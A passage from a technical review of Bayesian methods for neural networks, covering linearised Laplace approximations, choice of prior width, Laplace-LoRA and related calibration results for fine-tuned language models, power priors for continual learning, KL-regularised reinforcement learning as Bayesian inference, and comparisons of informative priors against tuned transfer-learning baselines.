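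$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)\sim\mathcal N\big(f(x,\theta^*),\;J(x)\Lambda^{-1}J(x)^\top\big).$$

In the two-weight network, the gradient of the product at $(1,1)$ is $(1,1)$, which has no component along the valley. The linearised product therefore has a variance of $2/20{,}001$, or a standard deviation of about 0.01, which matches the uncertainty that should remain after 10,000 observations with unit noise. In the $\tanh$ problem, the linearised predictions closely resembled those from long-run sampling, although they used the same Gaussian that had failed in the real network. On several standard classification datasets, linearised predictions did much better than sampled ones and at least as well as the trained weights alone.

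The repair changes the uncertainty to that of a linear model whose input features are the network's gradients. This uncertainty reflects combinations of those features that the training data didn't determine. It leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves, because the gradients stay fixed at their values at $\theta^*$, and it doesn't account for other minima.

In regression, the average prediction is exactly that of the trained network. In classification, averaging usually keeps the same answer but lowers the confidence. For example, a logit of 4 on a yes-or-no question gives yes a probability of 0.98. If the logit varies around 4 with a standard deviation of 3, the average probability is about 0.87.

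If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, linearising the network changes nothing, because the outputs are already linear in those weights. Daxberger and colleagues' software treats only the last layer as uncertain by default. This avoids the sampling problem but assumes that the weights in every earlier layer are known exactly.

The covariance matrix is the obstacle to sampling all the weights at once. Antorán Cabiscol avoids forming it by treating each posterior sample from the linear model as the solution to an optimisation problem, which stochastic gradient descent can solve. This made linearised Laplace possible for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights trained on 1.2 million images, without assuming that any of its weights are independent.

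### How wide should the prior be?

Wherever the data leave a direction undetermined, the prior sets the Gaussian's width, so someone has to choose its variance $\gamma^2$. One way is to try several values and compare predictions on held-out data. Another is to maximise the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood, which needs no held-out data. With $NG$ for the summed Gauss-Newton matrix, the estimate is

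$$\log p(D)\approx\log p(D\mid\theta^*)-\frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2}-\tfrac12\log\det\big(I+\gamma^2NG\big).$$

The middle term penalises a prior too narrow for the trained weights, and the last term penalises one that is needlessly wide. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\gamma^2=\frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}{D_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the same effective dimension as in Spokoiny's analysis, roughly the number of directions that the data determine. The prior's variance is thus the squared length of the weights, shared out among those directions. If training leaves the weights longer than the data require, this method chooses too wide a prior.

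The formula assumes that $\theta^*$ is the mode under the prior it evaluates. The linearised model's objective has the same gradient at $\theta^*$ as the network's own objective, so $\theta^*$ is the linearised model's mode only if training with that prior has converged. Antorán Cabiscol identifies early stopping, noisy optimisation and normalisation layers as incompatible with the standard procedure. Normalisation layers are the most awkward of these because shrinking the weights in front of one leaves the predictions unchanged and always lowers the weight-decay penalty, so no non-zero setting of those weights can be a mode.

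The correction still linearises at the trained weights, but it finds the linearised model's own mode and uses the length of that mode in the formula. Finding the mode is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. The mode depends on $\gamma^2$, so the correction alternates between updating the mode and updating $\gamma^2$ until both stop changing. For networks with normalisation layers, it also uses a separate prior precision for each normalised group of weights.

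Suppose training without weight decay ends at $(10,\,0.1)$ in the two-weight network. The squared length is 100 and the data determine one direction, so the standard formula gives a precision of 0.01, as in Pal and Rai's example. The linearised model can make the same predictions with weights of about $(0.002,\,0.2)$, whose squared length is 0.04, so the corrected precision is 25, which is 2,500 times larger.

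### Laplace on low-rank adapters

Most Bayesian work on language models applies the Gaussian after fine-tuning. The reason, according to *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023), is that large pre-trained models are fairly well calibrated (their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right) but become overconfident when fine-tuned on a small dataset.

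Laplace-LoRA fine-tunes low-rank adapters in the ordinary way and then fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian around the trained adapter weights. The prior on these weights is isotropic and centred on zero, and its precision is chosen using the marginal likelihood. Predictions use the linearised network. The method treats the pre-trained weights as known exactly, so the Gaussian contains none of the curvature from pre-training.

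The main experiments used LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model, with about 6 million adapter weights, on six sets of common-sense questions. The table gives the calibration error and the average loss after 5,000 steps.

| Task | Calibration error, adapters alone (%) | Calibration error, Laplace-LoRA (%) | Loss, adapters alone | Loss, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 31.2 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 0.60 |
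| WinoGrande, medium | 23.0 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

On the remaining task, ARC-Challenge, the loss fell from 3.28 to 0.88. Accuracy hardly changed on any task. Fitting the Gaussian added only 1 to 5 per cent to memory use. A diagonal Gaussian, which ignores interactions between weights, gave no consistent improvement. Ignoring the interaction in the two-weight network also makes the error bar wrong, at 0.014 instead of 0.01.

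These are large gains over a badly overconfident baseline, but a much simpler method gets most of them. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, and the model chose correctly 67.3 per cent of the time. Assigning a probability of 67.3 per cent to every answer it chose would give almost no calibration error and a loss of 0.63, close to Laplace-LoRA's 0.60.

Yang and colleagues also compared Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power and then renormalises. They chose that power and tuned Laplace-LoRA's prior on the same held-out data. Laplace-LoRA had the lower loss on all six tasks, by 0.01 to 0.05, and the lower calibration error on five.

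The uncertainty estimates helped less on questions unlike the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the adapters alone had a calibration error of 34.2 per cent on health questions and 35.2 per cent on law questions. Laplace-LoRA reduced these to 17.9 and 24.7 per cent.

### Setting the prior before fine-tuning

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, found that the marginal likelihood can fail badly in this setting. When they trained adapters without a prior, it gave precisions orders of magnitude lower than their own estimate. The cause is the assumption, which Antorán Cabiscol questioned, that the trained weights are the mode. Adapters also start with one of their two matrices set to random values. Without a prior, nothing shrinks the values that the data never determined, so they add to the length in the formula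 for $\gamma^2$.

Their alternative sets the precision before fine-tuning, from the pre-trained model's errors on the training examples. Take a yes-or-no task. Let $r_n$ be the label of example $n$ minus the pre-trained model's probability of yes, and let $g_n$ be the gradient of that probability with respect to the adapted weights. A single weight update has to serve every example, so if the prior gives each entry of the update a variance of $s$, the errors on different examples should be correlated:

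$$\mathbb E[r_nr_m]\approx s\,g_n^\top g_m,\qquad n\neq m.$$

If examples with similar gradients tend to have errors in the same direction, a large update is plausible. If the errors look unrelated, $s$ is near zero and the prior should hold the adapter close to the pre-trained model. Fitting $s$ to all the pairs by least squares gives the precision. The calculation took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning. Because it uses the labels, the prior depends on the fine-tuning data, though not on the fine-tuning run.

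The experiments used RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, on three sentiment tasks and one news-topic task. These are the calibration errors, in per cent, with 1,024 examples, of which a fifth served as held-out data:

| Task | Adapters alone | Marginal likelihood | Prior predictive matching | Adapters with a temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.4 | 47.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
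| Customer reviews | 6.0 | 30.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Movie reviews | 8.5 | 29.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| SST-2 | 5.5 | 26.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The marginal likelihood made the model severely underconfident. Prior predictive matching, which did not use the held-out data, reduced the error relative to the adapters alone by more than half on AG News and movie reviews, by 42 per cent on customer reviews, and by 35 per cent on SST-2. A single temperature reduced the error further on all four datasets, but fitting it requires the held-out data.

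It is not obvious why the marginal likelihood worked for LLaMA2-7B but failed here. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference, because with 4,096 examples the marginal likelihood's calibration error on SST-2 fell to 3.7 per cent. The model and the training settings also differed. When Kuśmierczyk and colleagues trained the adapters under their estimated prior, selecting precisions by marginal likelihood gave values close to that prior and matched the new method's calibration, but accuracy was lower on the smallest training sets.

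The linearised network causes a further mismatch. If $U$ and $V$ are the adapter's two trained matrices, perturbing both changes their product by

$$\delta U\,V+U\,\delta V+\delta U\,\delta V .$$

The linearised network keeps the first two terms and drops the last, which is the only one present at zero, where the prior is centred. As a result, the precision that gave the best predictions fell roughly in proportion to the adapter's rank (the inner dimension of the product), while the estimated precision falls only in proportion to the square root of the rank. At rank 64 on AG News, the estimate was 835 and the best value was 158. The average loss was 0.49 with the estimate and 0.30 with the best value, although applying a temperature removed nearly all of the difference.

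### Uncertainty from only some of the weights

Another way to save memory is to fit the Gaussian to a subset of the weights and fix the rest at their trained values. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that in an idealised large-data setting, fitting only a subset never gives a larger average predictive variance than linearised Laplace on all the weights. Adding weights to the subset never lowers the variance.

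The earlier precision matrix, with 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, shows how much variance can be lost. If a prediction equals the difference between the two weights, its variance is 2. Fixing the second weight reduces this to 0.2, because the data determined the sum of the weights much better than either one alone.

The theorem fits the results in Laplace-LoRA, where a Gaussian on only the output layer's adapters left the calibration error on medium WinoGrande at 22.6 per cent. But the theorem doesn't show that every subset is actually overconfident, since the full Gaussian's variance may itself be too large.

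The choice of subset also matters. An existing method keeps the weights with the lowest individual precision, which are the most uncertain, but many of them are uncertain because they hardly affect the output. Raha and colleagues instead keep the weights with the largest average squared gradients. They prove that, if the gradients have a certain symmetric structure and all the weights have the same prior variance, this choice is the best possible with enough data and the existing method is the worst.

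The tests used a song-dating network with 98,801 weights and an image classifier with 1.7 million. In both, the new subsets gave error bars closer to the full Gaussian's. On the song data, the existing method's 95 per cent intervals contained too few of the true values at every subset size.

### Calibration and the true posterior

Many different distributions over the weights can give good calibration on the test data. In the two-weight network, linearised predictions don't depend on the Gaussian's width along the valley, so even perfect calibration would give no evidence about that width. Temperature scaling improves calibration without using any distribution over the weights.

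A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is useful. With only 64 examples of AG News, choosing the prior by marginal likelihood gave a slightly lower calibration error than using the adapters alone (10.6 per cent compared with 11.9). But the resulting prior was so wide that averaging over the logits changed many of the answers, and accuracy fell from 85.5 to 39.8 per cent.

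The same model's uncertainty also failed to separate news stories from film reviews. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen review gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen news story. Guessing would give 0.5. The marginal likelihood gave 0.36, and prior predictive matching gave 0.86. Tests like this one are a stricter check on the error bars than calibration is, because a model that is equally confident about every input fails them.

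Only a comparison with the posterior itself can show whether the Gaussian has the right shape. The clearest such comparison here, by Immer and colleagues, involved two weights. It supported the linearised predictions, but the Gaussian visibly had the wrong shape. To sample a language model's pre-training posterior for such a comparison, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs at least one gradient over the whole dataset per step, and each of these gradients takes about as much computation as pre-training did.

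This check is more realistic with adapters. At the training speed that Kuśmierczyk and colleagues report, a gradient over 64 examples takes about 0.4 seconds, so a million such gradients would take less than five days.

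## Should pre-training count in full when the task changes?

Pre-training should count in full only if a single setting of the weights can fit both datasets well and the developer cares about each dataset in proportion to its size. Fine-tuning often fails the second condition and sometimes the first. The usual remedy is to widen the prior by some factor, which keeps its shape but weakens its influence. Both problems come from the update itself, so they would remain even if the exact posterior replaced the Gaussian.

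### One set of weights for both datasets

The recursion multiplies one likelihood per dataset, all with the same $\theta$, as Adel (2025) sets out in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*. The update therefore treats the observations as exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. It gives no extra weight to the latest examples, even if they come from the task the model is about to perform.

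The likelihood covers only outputs given inputs, so the pre-training and fine-tuning datasets can contain very different inputs, but a problem arises when the same input calls for different outputs. For example, on a web forum one question often follows another, whereas in an instruction dataset an answer follows each question.

Kessler and colleagues demonstrate the failure with a model simple enough for exact updating. The unknown $\theta$ is the mean of the data, but the first dataset has a mean of −1 and the second a mean of +1. With equal amounts of data, the estimate ends at 0, which fits neither. With 1,000 observations from the first dataset and 10 from the second, unit noise and a flat prior, it is

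$$\frac{1000\times(-1)+10\times1}{1010}\approx-0.98 .$$

The posterior standard deviation is 0.03, so the new dataset's mean is 63 standard deviations from the estimate. The calculation is correct, but the model is misspecified because it has one mean and the data have two.

A richer model can remove the conflict by including an input $c$ that is −1 for old data and +1 for new data. If the mean is $a+bc$, with standard Gaussian priors on $a$ and $b$, the old data determine $a-b$ and the new data determine $a+b$. After the same 1,000 and 10 observations, the exact update predicts −1.00 for old inputs and 0.95 for new ones, even though the old data count in full. The same may be true of a language model if its fine-tuning data have a distinctive format, such as marked turns in a conversation, because the format can serve as $c$. But Kessler and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure a model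 is well specified without data from all the tasks.

### Sampling the posterior on five toy tasks

Kessler and colleagues tested a network with ten hidden units on five tasks that shared the same output. In each task, the network had to separate circles from squares on a plane, and the boundary between them extended further to the right with every task. Misspecification can't explain the forgetting they observed, because the same network learned all five tasks when trained on them together. Exact sequential updating should therefore have worked.

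For each task, Kessler and colleagues ran 20 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains, discarding the first 1,000 steps of each and keeping the next 10,000. They used held-out samples to choose the number of Gaussians in the mixture that became the next task's prior. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds and got similar results on a second set of five toy tasks. A much cruder diagonal Gaussian did clearly better when each task had its own output layer. They infer that the separate layers, not the posterior, preserved the old knowledge in that case.

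The chains passed the usual convergence checks, and weights drawn from the mixture did as well on the current task as the original samples. The researchers still attribute the forgetting to the mixture, so the experiment is evidence against using a fitted density as the next prior, not against exact Bayesian updating. A Gaussian prior could have the same fault, giving too little probability to weights that suit the next task even if weights drawn from it predict pre-training text well.

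Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021), in *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning*, point out that each approximation error enters the next prior, so errors grow along a sequence of tasks. Sequential updating also needs a compromise that suits every task. They instead learn a separate posterior for each task, with a second network generating all of them. The system must then work out which task a new input belongs to, which turned out to be its main limitation. A system that keeps a separate low-rank adapter for each task must likewise choose which adapter to use.

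*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that an exact Bayesian learner never forgets, even if its model is misspecified. The apparent contradiction comes from a different definition of forgetting. In the paper, a learner forgets if updating on data drawn from its own predictions changes those predictions on average, since such data carry no new information. In the one-weight example, predictions after dataset $A$ have a mean of 1.8, so updating on an observation drawn from them leaves the estimate at 1.8 on average. The two-means model also passes this test, although its performance on the old data gets worse as new data arrive. In a linear regression example, gradient descent and a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance failed the test.

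### Widening the prior

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues multiply the prior's covariance by a factor $\kappa\ge1$, which changes the precision matrix to $\Lambda/\kappa$ and keeps the centre at the checkpoint. They reason that more pre-training data keep narrowing the posterior over the best weights for pre-training, but can still leave the best weights for another task uncertain.

In the earlier two-weight example, the pre-trained weights were $(1,0)$ and the fine-tuning optimum was $(2,3)$. A factor of 100 reduces the old precisions from 500 and 1 to 5 and 0.01, which gives

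$$\theta_1=\frac{5\times1+10\times2}{15}\approx1.67,\qquad \theta_2=\frac{0.01\times0+10\times3}{10.01}\approx3.00 .$$

| Factor $\kappa$ | Updated weights | Rise in pre-training loss | Fine-tuning loss above minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.02, 2.73) | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | (1.17, 2.97) | 11.4 | 3.5 |
| 100 | (1.67, 3.00) | 115.6 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | (2.00, 3.00) | 252.0 | 0.0 |

The ratio between the two precisions is 500 to one in every row, so the prior always penalizes changes to the first weight more heavily than equal changes to the second. At 10,000, both penalties are so weak that the result is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

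Anyone who tunes the penalty strength in EWC is already choosing such a factor. If the original prior is negligible, setting $\lambda=N/\kappa$ gives the same penalty.

Widening the prior doesn't fix a misspecified model. In the two-means example, a factor of 100 reduces the 1,000 old observations to the equivalent of 10, and the estimate goes back to 0. With a much larger factor, the model would fit the new data but not the old. Which is better depends on what the model is for. Adel distinguishes continual learning, where performance on every task matters, from transfer learning, where only the new task does. A developer who cares equally about average performance on the old and new data should give the two datasets equal total weight, however many examples each contains. At Olmo's ratio of pre-training to later training, that means a factor of about 130.

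### Power priors and shifting weights

Statisticians have a similar problem with clinical trials, where an earlier trial may resemble the current one without matching it. Ibrahim and Chen's power prior, proposed in 2000, raises the old likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta\mid A,\alpha)\;\propto\;p(A\mid\theta)^{\alpha}\,p(\theta).$$

*From priors to performance* (2026) explains that $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary sequential update and $\alpha=0$ ignores the old data. Raising a likelihood to a power below one is called tempering, and it produces a tempered posterior. The samplers that estimate learning coefficients also temper the likelihood, with a power of $1/\log N$.

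*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a Gaussian likelihood and a flat original prior, the power prior divides the old variance by $\alpha$. This is the same as multiplying the variance by $\kappa=1/\alpha$. The two methods differ when the original prior is informative, because the power prior weakens only the data. If the second weight's precision of 1 came entirely from weight decay, a power of 0.01 would leave that precision at 1, and the weight would move to 2.73 instead of 3.00. In a network's flat directions, where the original prior supplies nearly all the precision, the choice of method can change the penalty by a factor of $\kappa$.

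Pawel and colleagues also note that, for Gaussian models, a fixed power is equivalent to letting the two datasets have different parameters. Let the best weight for the new task equal the old one plus a random shift with variance $\omega^2$. If the old posterior has variance $\sigma^2$, the prior for the new task has variance $\sigma^2+\omega^2$, which is the same as using

$$\kappa=1+\frac{\omega^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

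This is an ordinary Bayesian model without tempering. It also shows that using the same factor for every weight rests on a questionable assumption. In the two-weight example, a factor of 100 implies a shift with a standard deviation of 0.44 for the first weight and 9.9 for the second. It is hard to see why a new task should shift a poorly determined weight 22 times as far as a well-determined one. Adding a shift variance of 0.2 to both weights instead gives $(1.67,\,2.77)$, so the first weight moves as far as before and the second keeps a little more of its old value.

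The formula implies that the factor should increase with the amount of pre-training, because $\sigma^2$ shrinks as data accumulate while $\omega^2$ does not. A value tuned for one checkpoint would then be too small for another trained on ten times as many tokens.

### How large should the factor be?

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the power that best predicts the new data on average:

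$$\alpha^*=\frac{D}{2N\bar K+D}.$$

$D$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of old observations, and $\bar K$ the average Kullback-Leibler divergence per observation between the old and new distributions. The old data then count as $\alpha^*N$ observations, which cannot exceed $D/2\bar K$ however large $N$ is.

For the two-means example, the divergence is 2, so $\alpha^*$ is 1/4,001. The 1,000 old observations together count as a quarter of one observation, and a billion would also count as no more than a quarter. With ten new observations, the estimate is then 0.95.

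If the two distributions are identical, $\alpha^*$ is 1 and the old data count in full. If they differ, giving the old data full weight can be worse than ignoring them.

Trusting the old data too much does more harm than trusting them too little. In Reznik's approximation, using $c$ times the best power adds $\tfrac12(c-1-\ln c)$ per parameter to the total loss on the new data, which is 3.3 for a power ten times too high and 0.7 for one ten times too low. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues saw the same asymmetry when fine-tuning an image classifier. Factors that were too small, which trust the old data too much, hurt accuracy much more than factors that were too large.

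Reznik also compares discounting the old data with using less of it. Keeping all the data at a reduced weight predicts better than keeping a subset at full weight, by up to half a unit of loss per parameter, because the prior's centre is still based on all the data. Widening a Laplace prior keeps this advantage, since its centre, the checkpoint, came from all of pre-training.

For Instella-MoE's 16 billion weights and 7.1 trillion tokens, a divergence of 0.01 per token would give a scaling factor of about 10, and a divergence of 0.1 would give about 90. These figures are very rough. The derivation assumes a smooth model with an invertible Fisher information matrix, and a developer doesn't know the divergence before fine-tuning.

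### Is a tuned factor still Bayesian?

If the factor is fixed before seeing the new data, the update is Bayesian in the model with shifting weights. If the factor is unknown, the standard approach is to give it a prior and infer it from the data.

With one parameter and two datasets, this works badly. Pawel and colleagues gave the power $\alpha$ a uniform prior, with a mean of 0.5. The posterior mean rises only to 0.6, even with unlimited new data that agree perfectly with the old. In two trials of a treatment for a gut infection, the risk ratios were 1.16 and 1.17, yet the posterior for $\alpha$ hardly differed from its prior. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) proves for generalised linear models that any discrepancy between the datasets drives $\alpha$ to zero as data accumulate, but that $\alpha$ doesn't converge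 to one even when they agree perfectly.

Pawel and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from having only two datasets, which provide a single comparison no matter how many observations they contain. Reznik regards the collapse to zero as correct, because the best power also goes to zero as the old dataset grows, while the number of observations that dataset is worth stays finite. The difficulty may be smaller for a neural network, since each weight provides a separate comparison, but pooling those comparisons requires assuming that every weight shifts in proportion to its uncertainty.

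In practice, developers try several factors and keep the one that works best on held-out examples of the new task, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did. This resembles empirical Bayes, which *ANPP* (2024) describes as a common way to choose the power according to how well the datasets agree. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues defend learning a prior from data, provided the same labelled examples aren't also used in the likelihood. They didn't follow this rule strictly, because they chose the settings using validation images and then retrained on the training and validation images together. Using the validation images twice is probably harmless when they determine only a few numbers, but the result is not a strict Bayesian update.

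Discounting also makes the order of the datasets matter. In the one-weight example, halving the precision between the two steps gives 2.55 for $A$ then $B$ and 2.19 for $B$ then $A$, compared with 2.3 in either order without the discount. This dependence on order is reasonable if the last dataset is the one of interest. But discounts compound, so two rounds of fine-tuning with a factor of 100 each divide the precision from pre-training by 10,000.

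Ordinary fine-tuning makes a similar choice through the number of steps. In the two-weight example, ten steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and no penalty move each weight 65 per cent of the way to its new optimum. A prior with a precision of 5.4 on both weights gives the same result. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) proves a general version of this equivalence for linearised models with squared error, where a model briefly trains on the examples in its prompt. The number of steps sets the strength of the implied prior, and Wakayama chooses it by how well the resulting model explains the examples. However, the shape of the implied prior depends on the new data and on which weights are trainable, not on the curvature of the pre-training loss.

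### Tokens are not independent observations

Multiplying the Fisher information by 7.1 trillion treats every token as a separate piece of evidence. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the gradients from successive tokens would be uncorrelated even though neighbouring tokens depend on each other, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. But a real model makes related errors throughout a document, for example when the author has an unusual style, and many documents appear more than once.

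Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens and the gradients of any two tokens in it have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the document's total gradient is then $1+999\times0.01\approx11$ times as large as it would be with independent tokens. In that case, 7.1 trillion tokens would determine the weights about as well as 650 billion independent ones.

Correlation within the pre-training documents is a good reason to widen the Gaussian when using it for error bars, but a weaker reason to reduce the penalty. If the fine-tuning documents are equally correlated internally, their count needs the same correction, and dividing both terms of the objective by 11 doesn't move the minimum, apart from the small effect of the original prior. The penalty should become weaker only if the pre-training text is more repetitive than the fine-tuning text. A developer who only wants to imitate joint training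 should keep the full count, because joint training would also count every token.

### Which fine-tuning objectives are likelihoods?

Supervised fine-tuning fits Bayes' rule directly, because its summed cross-entropy loss is $-\log p(B\mid\theta)$. This still holds if the loss is computed only on the answers, since the likelihood is then conditional on the prompts. Making several passes through the data doesn't count it more than once, provided the penalty keeps its correct strength relative to the summed loss. The extra passes only bring the optimiser closer to the minimum.

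Reinforcement learning is different, because the model generates its own answers and a reward function scores them. A common objective maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pre-trained model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

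where $\pi_0(x)$ is the pre-trained model's probability of the text $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward and $Z$ is a normalising constant. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pre-trained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. If two answers have pre-trained probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1, then $\beta=0.5$ changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Without the divergence term, the optimum would put all the probability on the answer with the higher reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an AI agent's whole sequence of actions.

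The posterior in this result is a distribution over texts. It does not describe uncertainty about the weights, which are adjusted only to bring the model's output distribution close to $\pi^*$. The objective is therefore not a negative log likelihood of the weights, so adding a Laplace penalty to it does not give a Bayesian update of the pre-training posterior.

For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the divergence term is approximately a Fisher penalty, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$, with the Fisher information $F$ computed on the pre-trained model's answers to the fine-tuning prompts. It therefore penalises changes in the model's behaviour on those prompts, not on pre-training text in general. Its strength is set by $\beta$, which is unrelated to the number of pre-training tokens. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account gives little guidance on choosing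 settings like $\beta$.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, do have a natural likelihood. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the log-likelihood of the correct answer is $\log p$, but standard reinforcement learning maximises $p$ itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the relationship exact with the series

$$\log p=-(1-p)-\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-p)^3}{3}-\dots,$$

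of which standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The difference is greatest for hard problems. The likelihood multiplies the gradient of $p$ by $1/p$, so a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time gets 50 times the weight of one that it solves half the time, whereas standard reinforcement learning weights them equally. The paper's method samples several answers to each problem and averages the gradients of the correct ones only. Sampling more answers brings in more terms of the series, and in the limit the objective becomes a true log-likelihood, which could take the place of $\log p(B\mid\theta)$ in the update.

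## Does a fitted Gaussian prior beat ordinary fine-tuning?

A fitted Gaussian prior rarely does much better than well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning on the new task, but it can greatly reduce forgetting of the old one. The best-known gain on a new task was nine percentage points on a small image dataset, and most of it disappeared when another team tuned the baseline properly. The evidence that the prior reduces forgetting is stronger and includes results on language models. But replay, which mixes old data into the new training, has done better than weight penalties in direct comparisons on language models.

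A gain from a fitted prior could come from its centre, its curvature or the tuning of its strength. An isotropic penalty around the pre-trained weights has the same centre but no curvature, so it is the most useful comparison for identifying the source of a gain.

### Nine points on CIFAR-10

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They fitted the Gaussian with SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) instead of the Laplace approximation. SWAG continues the pre-training run with a modified learning rate, saves the weights at intervals, and centres the Gaussian on their average. Half of the covariance comes from how much each weight varied individually, and half from a few directions in which the weights varied together. Fitting the prior takes about as much computation as 30 extra passes through the pre-training data,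 but the prior can then be reused for any number of later tasks.

During training, the weights tend to move further in flat directions than in steep ones, and SWAG uses this movement to measure curvature indirectly. The distance they move also depends on the learning rate and batch size, so the Gaussian's overall width is a poor guide to how much data pre-training used. A scaling factor tuned on held-out images sets the width instead.

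With 1,000 labelled examples from CIFAR-10, the MAP estimate under this prior had an error rate of 27 per cent. Standard transfer, which starts from the pre-trained weights and uses ordinary weight decay, had 36 per cent. Averaging predictions over ten sets of sampled weights usually improved the results further.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attributed much of the gain to the covariance. On CIFAR-100, the learned covariance consistently beat an isotropic one with the same centre. A diagonal covariance, like EWC's, did much worse than one that included a few shared directions. They also moved the pre-trained weights along the Gaussian's five widest directions, and the CIFAR-10 test loss rose much less than it did along random directions. Moving along the directions that pre-training constrained least therefore did fairly little harm on the new task too.

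The gains were smaller in semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. On the Cityscapes street scenes, standard transfer scored 73.2 for overlap with the correct regions, and the best fitted prior with sampling scored 76.5. But sampling with an ordinary zero-centred prior scored 75.5, so the fitted prior added only one point.

### The same test with a tuned baseline

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, originally wanted to test whether these gains carried over to medical images. Using the same architecture and released weights and covariance, they reached 78 to 82 per cent accuracy with standard transfer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 examples, compared with 64 per cent in the original paper. They note that a separate team had also reached about 80 per cent with a similar network.

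For every dataset and training size, they drew three training sets, tuned each method on a held-out fifth of the examples, and then retrained on all the examples. They searched more settings for the learned covariance, because they tuned its scaling factor separately. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, except for the skin lesions, where it gives the area under the ROC curve (50 is chance and 100 is perfect).

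| Dataset and training examples | Weight decay towards zero | Isotropic prior at pre-trained weights | Learned covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 80.9 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Flowers, 510 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| Flowers, 1,020 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Pets, 370 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 57.4 |
| Aircraft, 500 | 22.5 | 25.9 | 24.5 |
| Aircraft, 1,000 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
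| Aircraft, 5,000 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 84.2 |
| Skin lesions, 1,000 | 85.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

Both the fitted prior and the baseline did better than in the original paper. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 examples, the fitted prior's accuracy rose from 73 to 83.5 per cent, but the baseline's rose by about 17 points, so the fitted prior's lead shrank from 9 points to 2.6.

Harvey and colleagues found negligible or negative gains from informed priors on two datasets (flowers and skin lesions), gains of 1.5 to 3 points on two others (CIFAR-10 and pets), and more than 8 points on aircraft. The aircraft gain came entirely from moving the prior's centre to the pre-trained weights, which added 10.7 points at 1,000 examples. Replacing the isotropic covariance with the learned one then lowered the result by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10 and pets, the learned covariance added 1.6 to 2.0 points over the isotropic one. With only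 three training sets per comparison, some of these differences could be noise.

Both informed priors did badly with one example per class. On pets, standard transfer scored 17.3 per cent, the isotropic prior 7.0 and the learned covariance 6.6. Tuning hyperparameters is hardly possible in this setting, because every class in the held-out fifth is missing from the training examples.

Harvey and colleagues also found two faults in the released code. It multiplied the diagonal part of the covariance by the scaling factor $\kappa$ but the low-rank part by $\kappa^2$. With a factor of 1,000, the low-rank part would have had 1,000 times too much variance relative to the diagonal part. The code also applied ordinary weight decay on top of the fitted prior. If the original comparison of diagonal and low-rank covariances used this code, part of the low-rank advantage may have come from a much weaker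 penalty in a few directions. Harvey and colleagues corrected both faults, but their best guess is that careful tuning of every method explains the stronger baseline.

They also tested the proposed explanation for the gains, that an informed prior brings the minimum of the training loss closer to the minimum of the test loss. On CIFAR-10, this happened for one of three training sets. The distance was about the same with both methods for another, and smaller with standard transfer for the third.

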